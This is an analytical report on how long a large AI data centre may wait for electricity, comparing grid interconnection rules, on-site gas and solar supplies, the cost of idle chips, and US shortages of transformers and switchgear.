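In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones within 60 days. The orders covered faster studies, cost sharing, sites with their own generators, services for users who can reduce their demand, and the study of power plants that serve nearby loads. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a "large load" as a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site. The orders don't change any operator's rules by themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out.

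The orders would also require large customers to sign agreements guaranteeing a minimum payment towards the transmission owner's costs, according to the law firm White & Case. Such a signed agreement would be much better evidence that a site will open than a place in the queue.

PJM asked FERC to pause its case while PJM consulted its members in a series of meetings from July to September (FERC, 2026). The main grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. Several operators other than PJM concentrated on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for customers who bring their own power plants (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

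PJM (2026) proposes to study large users and power plants together and to cut the projected study time from two years to one. Applicants would have to show earlier that they have the money and are ready to build. Sites willing to limit their use of the grid could get interim service while the utility builds the upgrades. PJM has asked for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

Some large customers dislike the plan. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined queue would slow down both power plants and data centres. Even if the plan works as PJM hopes, it would shorten only the study. The utility would still have to build the same lines, so taking a year off a 60-month wait would leave 48 months.

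FERC has already rejected most of another PJM plan, which would have let new data centres connect without bringing new power supply, provided PJM could cut them off first when the grid was short of power (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC found in October that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). It did allow changes to how PJM tracks large new users (Breslin, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, 2026).

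An earlier FERC order, from December 2025, is more useful to developers who need power quickly. It requires PJM to offer new services to data centres beside power plants. Under the older rules, such a site would probably have to wait for every upgrade needed for full service. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, the new interim service should provide faster but interruptible access to the grid.

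Texas runs its own grid and isn't covered by FERC's orders. In September 2026, the state's utility commission adopted rules for data centre connections that were softer than its March proposal. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects longer to meet their deadlines for receiving power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Both changes help developers whose real projects run late, but they also make it easier to hold a place in the queue for a project that may never happen, a problem Ghosh and colleagues would address with stricter entry requirements. A Texas law, SB 6, also requires large sites to cut their demand in grid emergencies, according to the Compute Law Blog.

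None of this justifies forecasting a much shorter wait for a site that has yet to apply. Ghosh and colleagues think a significant improvement is unlikely within two to three years.

### Generating power on site

A developer who can't wait for a grid connection can build a power supply at the site. The main options differ more in how long the developer must wait for them than in whether they work.

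| Supply | Approximate wait | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 4–5 years | Delay depends on other projects and on the utility |
| Large gas turbines | 5–8 years, including construction | Long factory backlog; exposed to gas prices |
| Small gas turbines and engines | 18–24 months for the turbines | Costlier power; local air pollution and noise |
| Fuel cells | Months, according to their makers | High purchase price; cells wear out; still needs gas |
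| Solar panels with batteries | About 2 years | Thousands of acres; expensive in cloudy places |

Large gas turbines produce 100 to 300 MW each and are the usual choice for a power station. Newkirk and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on power supplies, cite waiting lists of four to seven years. They assume that construction takes about 42 months and that 30% of the work can't start until the turbine arrives, which adds roughly a year after delivery. The table therefore gives a total of five to eight years. Their main calculation uses the fastest delivery that any manufacturer has reported, 36 months, which gives a working plant after four years.

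Small turbines, many of them derived from aircraft engines, produce about 30 to 60 MW each. Ghosh and colleagues put the lead time at 18 to 24 months. The turbines arrive nearly complete, and one trailer-mounted model of about 30 MW can be ready to run a day after it reaches the site. Developers can order fewer turbines if they add gas engines, which work like very large car engines and produce 5 to 18 MW each. Ghosh and colleagues describe a combination of six 38 MW turbines and 20 engines that totals 340 MW. If one turbine failed, the rest could still supply 302 MW, just enough for the example site.

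The engines can also go from low to full output in under a minute, whereas the turbines change by only 10–15% of their capacity a minute. Neither can keep up with the changes in power demand during a training run, when thousands of chips can pause and resume together within milliseconds. The site therefore also needs batteries, which take 9 to 15 months to arrive.

Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they cause far less air pollution than turbines. Bloom Energy, the best-known American maker, said in July 2025 that it would power an entire Oracle data centre within 90 days. That is a supplier's promise to one customer, and the wait for 300 MW would depend on how much of Bloom's output other buyers have already reserved. The cells also need replacing after several years, and the site needs a gas pipeline, as it would with turbines.

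Solar panels with batteries need no fuel and no pipeline. Newkirk and colleagues assume that permits and construction take 24 months. But the system has to get through the longest cloudy spell of the year, so the worst five days affect its cost far more than the average sunshine does. In their comparison, power costs 21 cents a kilowatt-hour at a dry site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California, although the two sites receive almost the same amount of sunlight over the year.

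Solar power also needs a lot of land. At 4.17 acres per megawatt of rated capacity, a site that averages 200 MW would need at least 3,300 acres, assuming that panels average a quarter of their rated output. Allowing for cloudy weeks would increase the area.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest using these supplies in sequence. The site opens after about 24 months on small turbines and batteries, receives its main transformers at around 36 months, and connects to the grid at 48 to 60 months, after which it can keep some of the generators as backup. Chips at such a site would probably start running two or more years before the grid connection, provided that the generators and their permits arrive on time.

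### Colossus 1

xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis showed how quickly this can be done, and at what cost to the neighbours. The company started with an empty factory, which saved it from having to put up a building. When the site began operating in mid-2024, it had a grid connection of only 8 MW, according to Latitude Media. At the 1.78 kW per chip that Epoch AI's method gives for an H100, that would have run about 4,500 of the 100,000 chips.

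xAI made up the difference with a dozen or so portable gas turbines, and had the 140 MW site running in 122 days. In 2025 the company brought in at least 20 more turbines. Michael Thomas, who runs the energy data company Cleanview, told Latitude Media that the speed "shocked everybody", and that other developers began pressing their contractors to work much faster.

The turbines stood near homes in south Memphis and reportedly had no pollution controls. Residents complained of smog and noise. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that University of Tennessee researchers did for TIME. It found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

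The legal dispute was about whether the turbines were temporary. Local officials had treated them as portable equipment that could run for up to 364 days without an air permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, disagreed and gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue xAI under the Clean Air Act. That summer the county gave xAI a permit to run 15 turbines until 2027. Litigation over the other turbines was still going on in late 2025, according to Latitude Media.

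Few developers can count on matching xAI's 122 days. xAI had an existing building, immediate access to turbines, and local officials who let it run them before it had a permit. Newkirk and colleagues expect rental turbines and spare power to run out as more companies look for them. Temporary permits also expire, and if a site's permit ends before its grid connection is ready, chips that have been running for two years can become idle again. A forecast that counts accelerators only when they start up will miss this.

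### What a year of waiting costs

Rented turbines and solar microgrids are expensive ways to make electricity, and most factories would never consider them. Newkirk and colleagues explain why AI companies do. They put a price on the computing that a company loses while its chips wait:

**value of lost compute = number of chips × idle hours × rental price per chip-hour**

The estimate uses the market price for renting an H100, $2.40 an hour, because an owner who can't get at least that much value from a chip would do better to rent it out. At that price, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year would cost 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40, or about $2.1 billion ($175 million a month). If the example site's supply reached only 200 MW, the 33,300 chips left idle would cost about $700 million a year.

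The lost computing then goes into the cost of each possible power supply. The usual measure is the levelised cost of energy, which divides everything a supply costs over its life by all the electricity it delivers. Newkirk and colleagues add one term:

**speed-adjusted cost = (construction + running costs + value of lost compute) ÷ electricity delivered**

The calculation adds up each item year by year and discounts later years by 7% a year, so a dollar or a kilowatt-hour counts for less the further in the future it falls.

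Delays in getting electricity are expensive because the computing a chip does is worth far more than the electricity it uses. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1 kW on average, so each missing kilowatt-hour means about $2.40 of lost computing, while grid power for industry can cost less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Spread over 25 years of electricity use, the loss from each year of delay adds roughly 20 cents to the cost of every kilowatt-hour.

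Newkirk and colleagues applied the formula to 100,000 H100s at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. They compared a grid connection, a gas plant and two kinds of solar microgrid. The first microgrid converts the panels' direct current to alternating current, which most buildings use, before distributing it around the site, while the second distributes direct current. Because panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, the second design needs less equipment and loses less power. It costs 18% less than the first on average, a saving of about 9 cents a kilowatt-hour.

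Without the added term, the grid is generally the cheapest option. With it, the results look like this:

| Cheapest option, share of locations | Gas plant takes 4 years | Gas plant takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current solar with batteries | 85% | 55% |
| Gas plant | almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |

The grid is still the better choice where its power is cheap and connections are quick. In East Texas and Georgia, industrial power costs less than 6 cents and a connection takes three years in the model. A solar site would open only a year earlier. Direct-current solar costs 27 cents even in sunny West Texas, so opening a year earlier doesn't quite make up for the higher cost of power. In the typical American location, solar is the better choice if an hour on a chip is worth more than $1.61.

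### How far to trust the solar result

The 24-month schedule for solar comes from an earlier study and from industry experts. Nobody seems to have built a direct-current microgrid of more than 100 MW for a data centre. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that some of the protective equipment isn't yet on the market and that most electricians and engineers are trained on alternating current. They also assume that developers have no trouble getting the land. If the build took 36 months, solar's advantage would shrink by about 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, enough to make another option better in many places. An alternating-current design would cost more but use equipment that installers already know.

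The wait for a grid connection is just as uncertain. Newkirk and colleagues estimate it from the median wait in each region for power plants that connected between 2018 and 2023, which they consider the best evidence available. The waits in their model range from 2.5 to 5 years. A data centre may wait less than a power plant, particularly if it accepts an interruptible connection, which would shrink solar's lead. It may also wait longer, because the data end before most of the current surge in applications.

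The comparison probably makes gas look worse than it is. The model uses a 36-month delivery time for both small and large turbines, but Ghosh and colleagues estimate 18 to 24 months for small ones. Adding a year of construction gives 30 to 36 months, so for a developer who would use small turbines, the 55% result looks more realistic than the 85% result. The model also keeps each site on one power supply for its whole life, while developers can start with turbines and move to the grid later, as they plan to do at Stargate Abilene.

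Other simplifications make a grid connection look cheaper. The model uses the ordinary industrial power price for a connected site and leaves out the cost of new substations and lines, which FERC wants large customers to help pay for.

The estimate uses the $2.40 rental price of an H100 and counts every month before opening as lost rent. That makes sense for a company that already has the chips. A company that hasn't bought them can order later and keep its money, so it loses less from a delay. The price of renting an H100 will also fall as better chips appear, so the fourth and fifth years of a delay would lose less rent than the first. On the other hand, the example site's newer chips do at least 2.5 times the work of an H100 and should rent for more. The $2.1 billion is a reasonable rough estimate for the site's first year of waiting, but I would not multiply it by five to estimate the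 loss from a five-year delay.

The argument for getting power quickly is therefore stronger than the argument for using solar. Even if a chip-hour were worth half as much as assumed, a year's delay would still cost a developer about $1 billion, far more than any likely saving on a year's electricity.

### Using less power at the peak

A site might also get connected sooner by promising to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%. That is close to one projection of what all the country's data centres will need in 2030.

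The 0.25% equals switching a site off for 22 hours a year, or cutting its power by a quarter for 88 hours. At $2.40 a chip-hour, the computing lost on 100,000 chips would be worth about $5.3 million a year. Waiting a year for an uninterrupted supply costs 400 times as much, so an owner with idle chips should prefer to accept the interruptions.

However, the 76 GW is a national total that comes from comparing demand with supply across whole regions. Flexible demand mainly relieves a shortage of generation. If a site's local line is full, flexibility helps only if the line is full for just a few hours a year. It also doesn't shorten the study unless the grid operator has separate rules for flexible sites. PJM's November proposal would create such rules, but FERC has yet to decide on it.

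Trials so far have been small. Ghosh and colleagues cite one at a commercial cloud data centre that cut power use by 25% for three hours while still meeting commitments to customers. Emerald AI ran the trial in Phoenix on a cluster of 256 GPUs. It shows that software can choose which jobs to slow down, but a site with 100,000 chips working on one job has no lower-priority work to postpone.

Training is awkward to interrupt because stopping some of the chips can stop the rest. The operator has to save the model's state before a shutdown, then reload it and get all the chips working together again. A sudden stop loses any work done since the last save. Inference is easier to interrupt because a company can often send requests to a data centre in another region.

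A large site can't always drop its demand at once, either. Some utilities limit how fast a customer's power use may change, because generators elsewhere have to adjust. Ghosh and colleagues report that Southern Company's limit is 20 MW a minute. At that rate, the example site would need 15 minutes to shut down.

Batteries would let the chips keep running while the site draws less power from the grid. The standard unit in Newkirk and colleagues' model supplies 60 MW for four hours, so five of them could power the whole example site through a typical evening peak. At the $40 to $60 per kilowatt-hour that Ghosh and colleagues quote, the 1,200 megawatt-hours of batteries would cost about $48 to $72 million before installation. Leaving the chips idle for two weeks would lose more than that, at $2.40 a chip-hour. In a cold spell that strained the grid for days, the batteries wouldn't help and the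 site would need generators.

Many data centres have backup generators, but switching to them without warning can disrupt the grid. On 22 July 2026, a routine fault on PJM's transmission system led data centres using nearly 3.9 GW to switch to their own generators, the largest such switch in PJM's history. The sudden loss of demand disturbed voltage and frequency across the eastern United States. PJM (2026) has since proposed rules that would require data centres to stay connected through such faults, and new sites may have to show that their equipment can do this before they receive power.

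## Ordering transformers and switchgear

The example site can't use a 300 MW power line until the substation at the end of it has its transformers and switchgear. A data centre takes roughly two years to build, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), and large transformers often take longer than that to arrive. If the owner orders them when construction starts, the building may be finished and full of chips before there is any way to power it.

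### How a transformer works

A transformer has two coils of wire, or windings, around a steel core. Alternating current in the input winding magnetises the core first in one direction and then in the other, 60 times a second on the American grid. The changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the output winding. Every turn of wire around the core has the same voltage across it, so the ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the turns:

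**output voltage ÷ input voltage = turns in output winding ÷ turns in input winding**

A transformer that lowers 138,000 volts (138 kV) to 34.5 kV has four turns in its input winding for every turn in its output winding. Almost all the power that goes in comes out, so when the voltage falls to a quarter, the current rises about fourfold. Transformers don't work with direct current, because a steady current produces a steady magnetic field, which induces no voltage in the output winding.

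The grid delivers power to large customers over three conductors, whose currents peak one after another, a third of a cycle apart. The current in each conductor is:

**current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)**

For the example site's 300 MW, the formula gives these currents:

| Voltage | Typical use | Current | Heat lost in the same wire, compared with 138 kV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 kV | Line to the site | 1,255 A | 1 |
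| 34.5 kV | Cables between buildings | 5,020 A | 16 times |
| 480 V | Inside a building | 361,000 A | About 83,000 times |

Carrying 300 MW across a campus at 480 V would take an impractical amount of copper, so the site lowers the voltage in two steps, with the second as close to the racks as possible.

### From the power plant to the building

A generator step-up unit is the transformer at a power plant. Data centres on the grid don't buy these units, but a shortage can delay new power plants that would add to the region's electricity supply.

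Surveys usually list the large step-down transformers at substations as "power transformers". The largest are about the size of a two-storey house and weigh up to 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026).

A pad-mounted transformer is much smaller. It sits in a steel cabinet on a concrete slab beside a building and lowers the voltage to about 480 V. If each one serves 3 MW, as each switchboard does at Meta's site, the example site needs 100 of them, and one missing unit would leave 1,000 chips idle.

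Switchgear, which includes circuit breakers, is installed on both sides of the transformers. When a cable short-circuits, the current can jump to many times its normal level and start a fire. A circuit breaker detects the jump and opens within a fraction of a second, cutting off the faulty circuit while the others keep running. It is unsafe to energise a circuit without its breaker, so a site that has all its transformers may still have to wait for switchgear before it can use them.

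### Two transformers out of three

Suppose the example site's substation needs three 100 MVA transformers, and only two have arrived. An MVA (megavolt-ampere) is a million volt-amperes, or volts multiplied by amps, and equals a megawatt when voltage and current rise and fall exactly together. In that case, the two transformers supply 200 MW, which runs 66,700 chips at full power and leaves 33,300 unused.

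In practice, voltage and current are slightly out of step, so each megawatt supplied takes up more than 1 MVA of a transformer's rating. The ratio of megawatts to MVA is called the power factor. At a power factor of 0.95, two transformers supply 190 MW, enough for 63,300 chips. All three would supply 285 MW, so an owner who bought exactly 300 MVA for a 300 MW site would have 5,000 chips idle.

The shortage gets worse if the utility or the owner insists on a spare, so that the site can lose any one transformer and keep running. The usable capacity is then that of one transformer fewer:

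| 100 MVA transformers installed | Chips running, no spare | Chips running, one spare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66,700 | 33,300 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 66,700 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If a site has two transformers and must keep one as a spare, two-thirds of the chips cannot run. The owner would be tempted to drop the spare requirement until the third transformer arrives, and to accept that half the running chips would stop if either one failed.

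A spare transformer costs far less than the computing lost while waiting for a replacement. *Making the connection* (2025), a survey by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, prices an American-made 20 MVA unit at about $1.28 million. If price rises in proportion to capacity, a 100 MVA unit costs about $6.4 million. At $2.40 per chip-hour, the 33,300 chips that depend on a transformer that size lose $1.9 million of computing a day without it, so a spare would pay for itself within four days of use. If a replacement takes a year or more, a spare is worth buying even if there is only a 1% chance of ever needing it.

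### How long the wait is

The most widely quoted lead times come from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, which measures them in weeks from when the supplier receives an order.

| Equipment | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 | In months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up units | 148 weeks | 143 weeks | 33 |
| Power transformers | 138 weeks | 128 weeks | 29 |
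| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers | 30 weeks | 46 weeks | 11 |
| Switchgear | 47 weeks | 44 weeks | 10 |

At the average lead time of 128 weeks, substation transformers ordered in December 2026 would arrive around May 2029. Many articles give a lead time of 144 weeks for step-up units.

The waits for large units were getting shorter, but the wait for three-phase pad-mounted units rose by more than half in one quarter. The switchgear average can also be misleading because it combines many kinds of equipment, so it helps to ask about a substation's circuit breakers separately. Bazilian and Baker's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* reports a 151-week wait for circuit breakers in late 2023.

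More recent estimates are broadly similar. In April 2026, Wood Mackenzie put lead times for data centre power equipment at 18 to 36 months, according to E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*. A month later, Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gave lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest.

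Other sources give lead times of up to five years, mostly because they measure different things. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reported an average of 120 weeks for large transformers in 2024, but individual lead times ranged from 80 to 210 weeks. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, gave a range of two to four years and mentioned one American factory quoting five. PwC's figure of up to four years, which pv magazine (2026) reported, is for high-capacity units only.

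The research firm Sightline Climate puts waits for high-power transformers at up to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. An earlier Power Magazine article gives the usual pre-pandemic wait as 30 to 60 weeks, so Sightline seems to be describing a slower class of transformer. For that class, five years is about double the old wait. Wood Mackenzie's average wait has also at least doubled, from a lower starting point.

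A single part can also delay a whole transformer. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports waits of three to five years for one maker's tap-changer bushings. A tap changer adjusts the number of winding turns in use to keep the output voltage steady when the grid's voltage drifts. Bushings insulate conductors where they pass through metal walls.

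At the other extreme, transformer broker Patrick Tarver says in POWER's *Transformers in 2026* that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation unit in 12 to 14 months. His estimate excludes design work because it starts when the buyer approves the engineering drawings. He also earns a 12–15% margin on what he sells. Still, utilities tend to buy from approved lists of familiar suppliers, so a buyer willing to look further could well get a transformer faster than average.

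The example site's 100 MVA transformers are much smaller than the largest that factories make. Without a supplier's quote, two and a half years is a sensible central estimate for delivery, with a range of about one to four years. Five years is possible but shouldn't be the default. The schedule should also allow time after delivery, because installation requires skilled crews and weeks of testing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid*.

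### Why factories can't catch up

The average wait for a transformer was about 50 weeks in 2021 and had more than doubled by 2024, when Elon Musk forecast a shortage. Wood Mackenzie estimates that American demand for power transformers rose 116% between 2019 and 2025. Demand for generator step-up units rose 274%, mostly because each new wind or solar farm needs one.

By 2025, yearly demand for power transformers was 39% higher than supply, so about 28% of it went unmet. For step-up units, demand was twice the supply. Data centres are now adding to the demand. The manufacturer Hubbell reported that data centres' purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). Data centres bought less than 2% of American power equipment at the start of the decade, and Wood Mackenzie expects them to buy 40% by 2030.

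Factories can't simply speed up a production line, because they build so few large transformers to the same design. The average is about 1.3 per design, as Pereira (2026) told PJM on behalf of the US Energy Department in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*. Each utility specifies its own voltages, dimensions and fittings. The American power system contains over 80,000 types of transformer, according to a NIAC report cited by Utility Dive.

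Much of the work is manual. Workers wind insulated copper around the core, and a mistake deep in a winding can ruin the whole unit when the factory tests it at high voltage. New staff need training before they can do this work. Hitachi's *Developing resilient clean energy supply chains* (2026) lists skilled labour among the industry's main limits, along with transport and supplies of copper, aluminium and electrical steel.

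The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals all point the same way so that it magnetises easily and wastes little energy as heat. Only one American mill makes it. Manufacturers pay a 50% tariff to import the steel, so many import finished cores from Canada and Mexico instead. In Wood Mackenzie's example, the price of the $1.28 million transformer rises to $1.41 million with imported steel and $1.36 million with an imported core.

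*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026), by Boyu Yao and Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, estimates whether there will be enough of these materials. Yao and Dvorkin calculated how many tons of each material are needed for a given capacity of each type of equipment, then compared the total with the supply likely to remain after other industries have taken their share. They found that copper could run short as early as 2027, followed by steel and nickel.

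If electricity demand keeps growing quickly, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers by 2030, according to the summary of Tuddenham's (2026) study in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. A severe trade disruption would raise the shortfall to about 25%. With modest growth in demand, there would be enough transformers. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall in grid equipment, so the outcome depends heavily on how many of them open. The estimate is about raw materials, but a shortage of factories or winders could also limit supply.

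Manufacturers could build more factories, but the last bust made them cautious. American developers added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then new demand dried up. According to Horton's *AI is going to run out of power* (2026), ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed plants in 2005 and laid off 10% of the staff in its transformer business. Its chief executive called overcapacity the industry's biggest problem of recent years. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* also attributes manufacturers' caution to past booms and busts. A new factory needs many years of orders to pay for itself, while forecasts of data centre demand can change within months, as PJM's did in 2026.

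### What a buyer can do

Ordering early is the most effective remedy. Large cloud companies now reserve transformers and switchgear while still planning a site, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have enough orders to fill their main production lines for three to four years, so buyers pay in advance to hold a place. For on-site power systems, this payment is typically 10–15% of the price.

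Early orders help the firms that place them, but they don't increase the supply of transformers, so other buyers wait longer, especially small utilities that can't pay years ahead. Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium", and the example site's owner could pay a very high one. If each missing unit costs $1.9 million a day in lost computing, paying triple the normal price to get one a month sooner would cost far less than waiting.

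Large buyers could also order the same design repeatedly, which would let the factory skip much of the engineering and let one site lend a unit to another. This is easier for a company building ten similar campuses than for a utility with decades of mismatched equipment. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, supports simpler designs but doubts that a government stockpile would be much use, because so few large units are interchangeable. Gordon also recommends funding for solid-state transformers, which change voltage electronically.

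A refurbished transformer can arrive much sooner than a new one if its voltages and capacity suit the site. But few are available. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023), a federal audit, found that utilities are keeping old units in service and that some can't afford to hold spares. Refurbished units are more useful for filling a gap of 50 or 100 MW than for supplying a large new campus.

Imports made up an estimated 80% of the US supply of large high-voltage transformers in 2025, according to *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025). Buying abroad gives access to more factories, including Chinese ones, but adds tariff and shipping costs. It may also expose the owner to new security rules.

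Manufacturers have announced several large American factories:

| Factory | Product | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | Large power transformers | Early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | Large power transformers | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Mississippi | Units of 10 to 160 MVA, up to 230 kV | 2029 |

*Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) describes a Mississippi plant that will make the kind of unit the example site needs, but too late for chips already in storage.

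Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 GVA of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, with the United States in the lead. Dividing that figure by 300 MW gives hundreds of sites a year, which overstates how many the new capacity could supply. Electricity usually passes through at least three transformers between a power plant and a rack, so each gigawatt of new demand needs several gigavolt-amperes of equipment. Replacing old units takes up more of the capacity.

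Wood Mackenzie expects the yearly shortage of step-up units to fall from over 700 in 2025 to 140 in 2030, as developers build fewer wind and solar farms. It expects the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted units to grow, because data centres and factories use so many of them. Pad-mounted units could therefore become a more common cause of delay, although an owner who is short of ten can still run 90% of the chips. Gordon thinks the overall shortage will probably last through 2030.

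None of this helps much if an owner already has the chips and wants them running within a year. Even Tarver's 12 to 14 months would be too long. A one-year forecast should count only transformers that are on site, have a confirmed delivery date, or can be moved from another of the owner's projects.

### Bloomberg's report on delayed sites

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that close to half of the American data centres planned for that year would open late or never. It relied on Sightline Climate's estimate that about 12 GW was due to open in 2026 and only a third was under construction. TechSpot, also citing Sightline, instead gives 140 projects totalling at least 16 GW, with about 5 GW under construction and 30–50% of the projects facing delay or cancellation.

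Bloomberg blamed shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries, and described a growing dependence on China. According to Tom's Hardware, the US imported fewer than 1,500 high-power transformers from China in 2022 and more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. China also supplied over 40% of US battery imports and close to 30% of imports in some categories of transformers and switchgear.

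The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* reports that China's direct share of American transformer imports has fallen from 27% to 10%. This can be consistent with Bloomberg's account, because Bloomberg's figures cover particular categories and the number of Chinese units can rise while China's share falls if imports from elsewhere rise faster. The coalition, which campaigns for tariffs, also says that imports have diversified only "on paper". A ban on Chinese transformers would hurt, but most of the supply would remain.

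The claim about delays is weaker. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that Sightline's figures mostly cover large, publicly announced projects, many of which never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use. In six months, their forecast of the capacity large cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1%, and their forecast for rented data centres had changed by less than 5%.

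SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in dismissing rival ones. But it describes delays at two sites in enough detail to be useful, and equipment was only part of the problem at both. At Nebius's New Jersey site, late equipment extended a planned four-month build to six months, and installation problems then extended it to ten or eleven. At Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, the causes of delay included permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia racks. SemiAnalysis also suspects that a transformer exploded there.

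Both sides agree that equipment is scarce, but they disagree about how many serious projects the shortage is stopping. SemiAnalysis has the better argument, because a developer who never ordered a transformer can't be waiting for one. The 50% figure shouldn't be applied to a site that already has its chips, because its owner is committed and has probably ordered the electrical equipment as well. A purchase order with a delivery date would be much better evidence of whether that site faces a delay than any national average.

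### Do off-grid sites avoid the wait?

Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, argues that a site with its own power supply will still have to wait for transformers. Horton is responding to the *Offgrid AI* white paper, which proposes powering data centres from private networks of solar panels and batteries. Horton accepts that this can work at 100 MW but says it won't at a gigawatt, because every large power network depends on custom-built high-voltage transformers. These have recently taken five years or more to arrive, so getting the panels within months doesn't help much.

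A large gas plant that feeds a high-voltage network needs step-up transformers, and the data centre needs other transformers to bring the voltage back down. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) finds that equipment shortages can delay AI power projects both on and off the grid.

But a private network often doesn't need the highest voltages, which are mainly useful over long distances. If each cable can carry 600 A, one three-phase circuit at 34.5 kV carries about 36 MW, so the example site would need nine circuits and a gigawatt site would need 28. At 138 kV, the gigawatt site would need only seven. Twenty-eight circuits require a lot of copper and trenching, but they are practical over a few kilometres.

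A solar farm that averages a gigawatt would cover about 8 km by 8 km even before allowing for cloudy weeks, so this approach would be difficult for the furthest panels. The developer can instead divide the site into ten blocks of 100 MW, each with its own panels and batteries, and connect them only with optical fibre. If 100 MW works, as Horton accepts, ten such blocks should work too. But a block with spare power can't supply one that is running short, so each needs larger reserves.

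With an alternating-current design, the blocks would still need pad-mounted transformers and switchgear, which take about a year to arrive. The direct-current design that Newkirk and colleagues favour replaces most of the transformers with electronic converters. That may only replace one shortage with another, because Yao and Dvorkin expect the country to be 30% short of other critical grid equipment by 2030 if demand stays high, twice the shortfall they expect for transformers.

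Horton's figure of five years is also near the top of the published range. Based on Wood Mackenzie's averages, a developer who orders large transformers at the start would wait two and a half to three years. That is longer than the 24 months solar advocates promise but shorter than many waits for a grid connection. Under Ghosh and colleagues' phased plan, the site can start operating before its main transformers arrive, running on small turbines and batteries for about a year.

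Other parts of an off-grid project can take longer than the transformers. Oracle and Stack Infrastructure planned a large campus in New Mexico that would run entirely on its own gas-fired power. Oracle switched from turbines to fuel cells when permits for the turbines wouldn't arrive in time, but the site still had no gas pipeline. SemiAnalysis now expects the site to first have power in 2029, but in June 2026 Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

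## Converting and steadying the power inside the building

The pad-mounted transformer beside a data hall supplies alternating current at about 480 V, but the chips inside need direct current at less than one volt. The equipment that converts the power loses some of it as heat. It also determines how the site responds when the chips' demand jumps or the grid's voltage dips, and a poor response to either can keep the site from using all its available power.

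### From 480 volts to less than one

Power goes first to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the servers running when the grid fails. One common kind is a cabinet of electronics connected to batteries that last just long enough to start a generator. A central unit typically serves 2 to 5 MW, according to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards. Other data centres put units of 3 to 4 kW in the racks, or use a spinning flywheel that drives a generator while a diesel engine starts.

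Switchboards then divide the supply. At Meta's 150 MW site, each main switchboard feeds smaller switchboards, which supply panels rated at up to 197.5 kW. Each panel serves a few racks.

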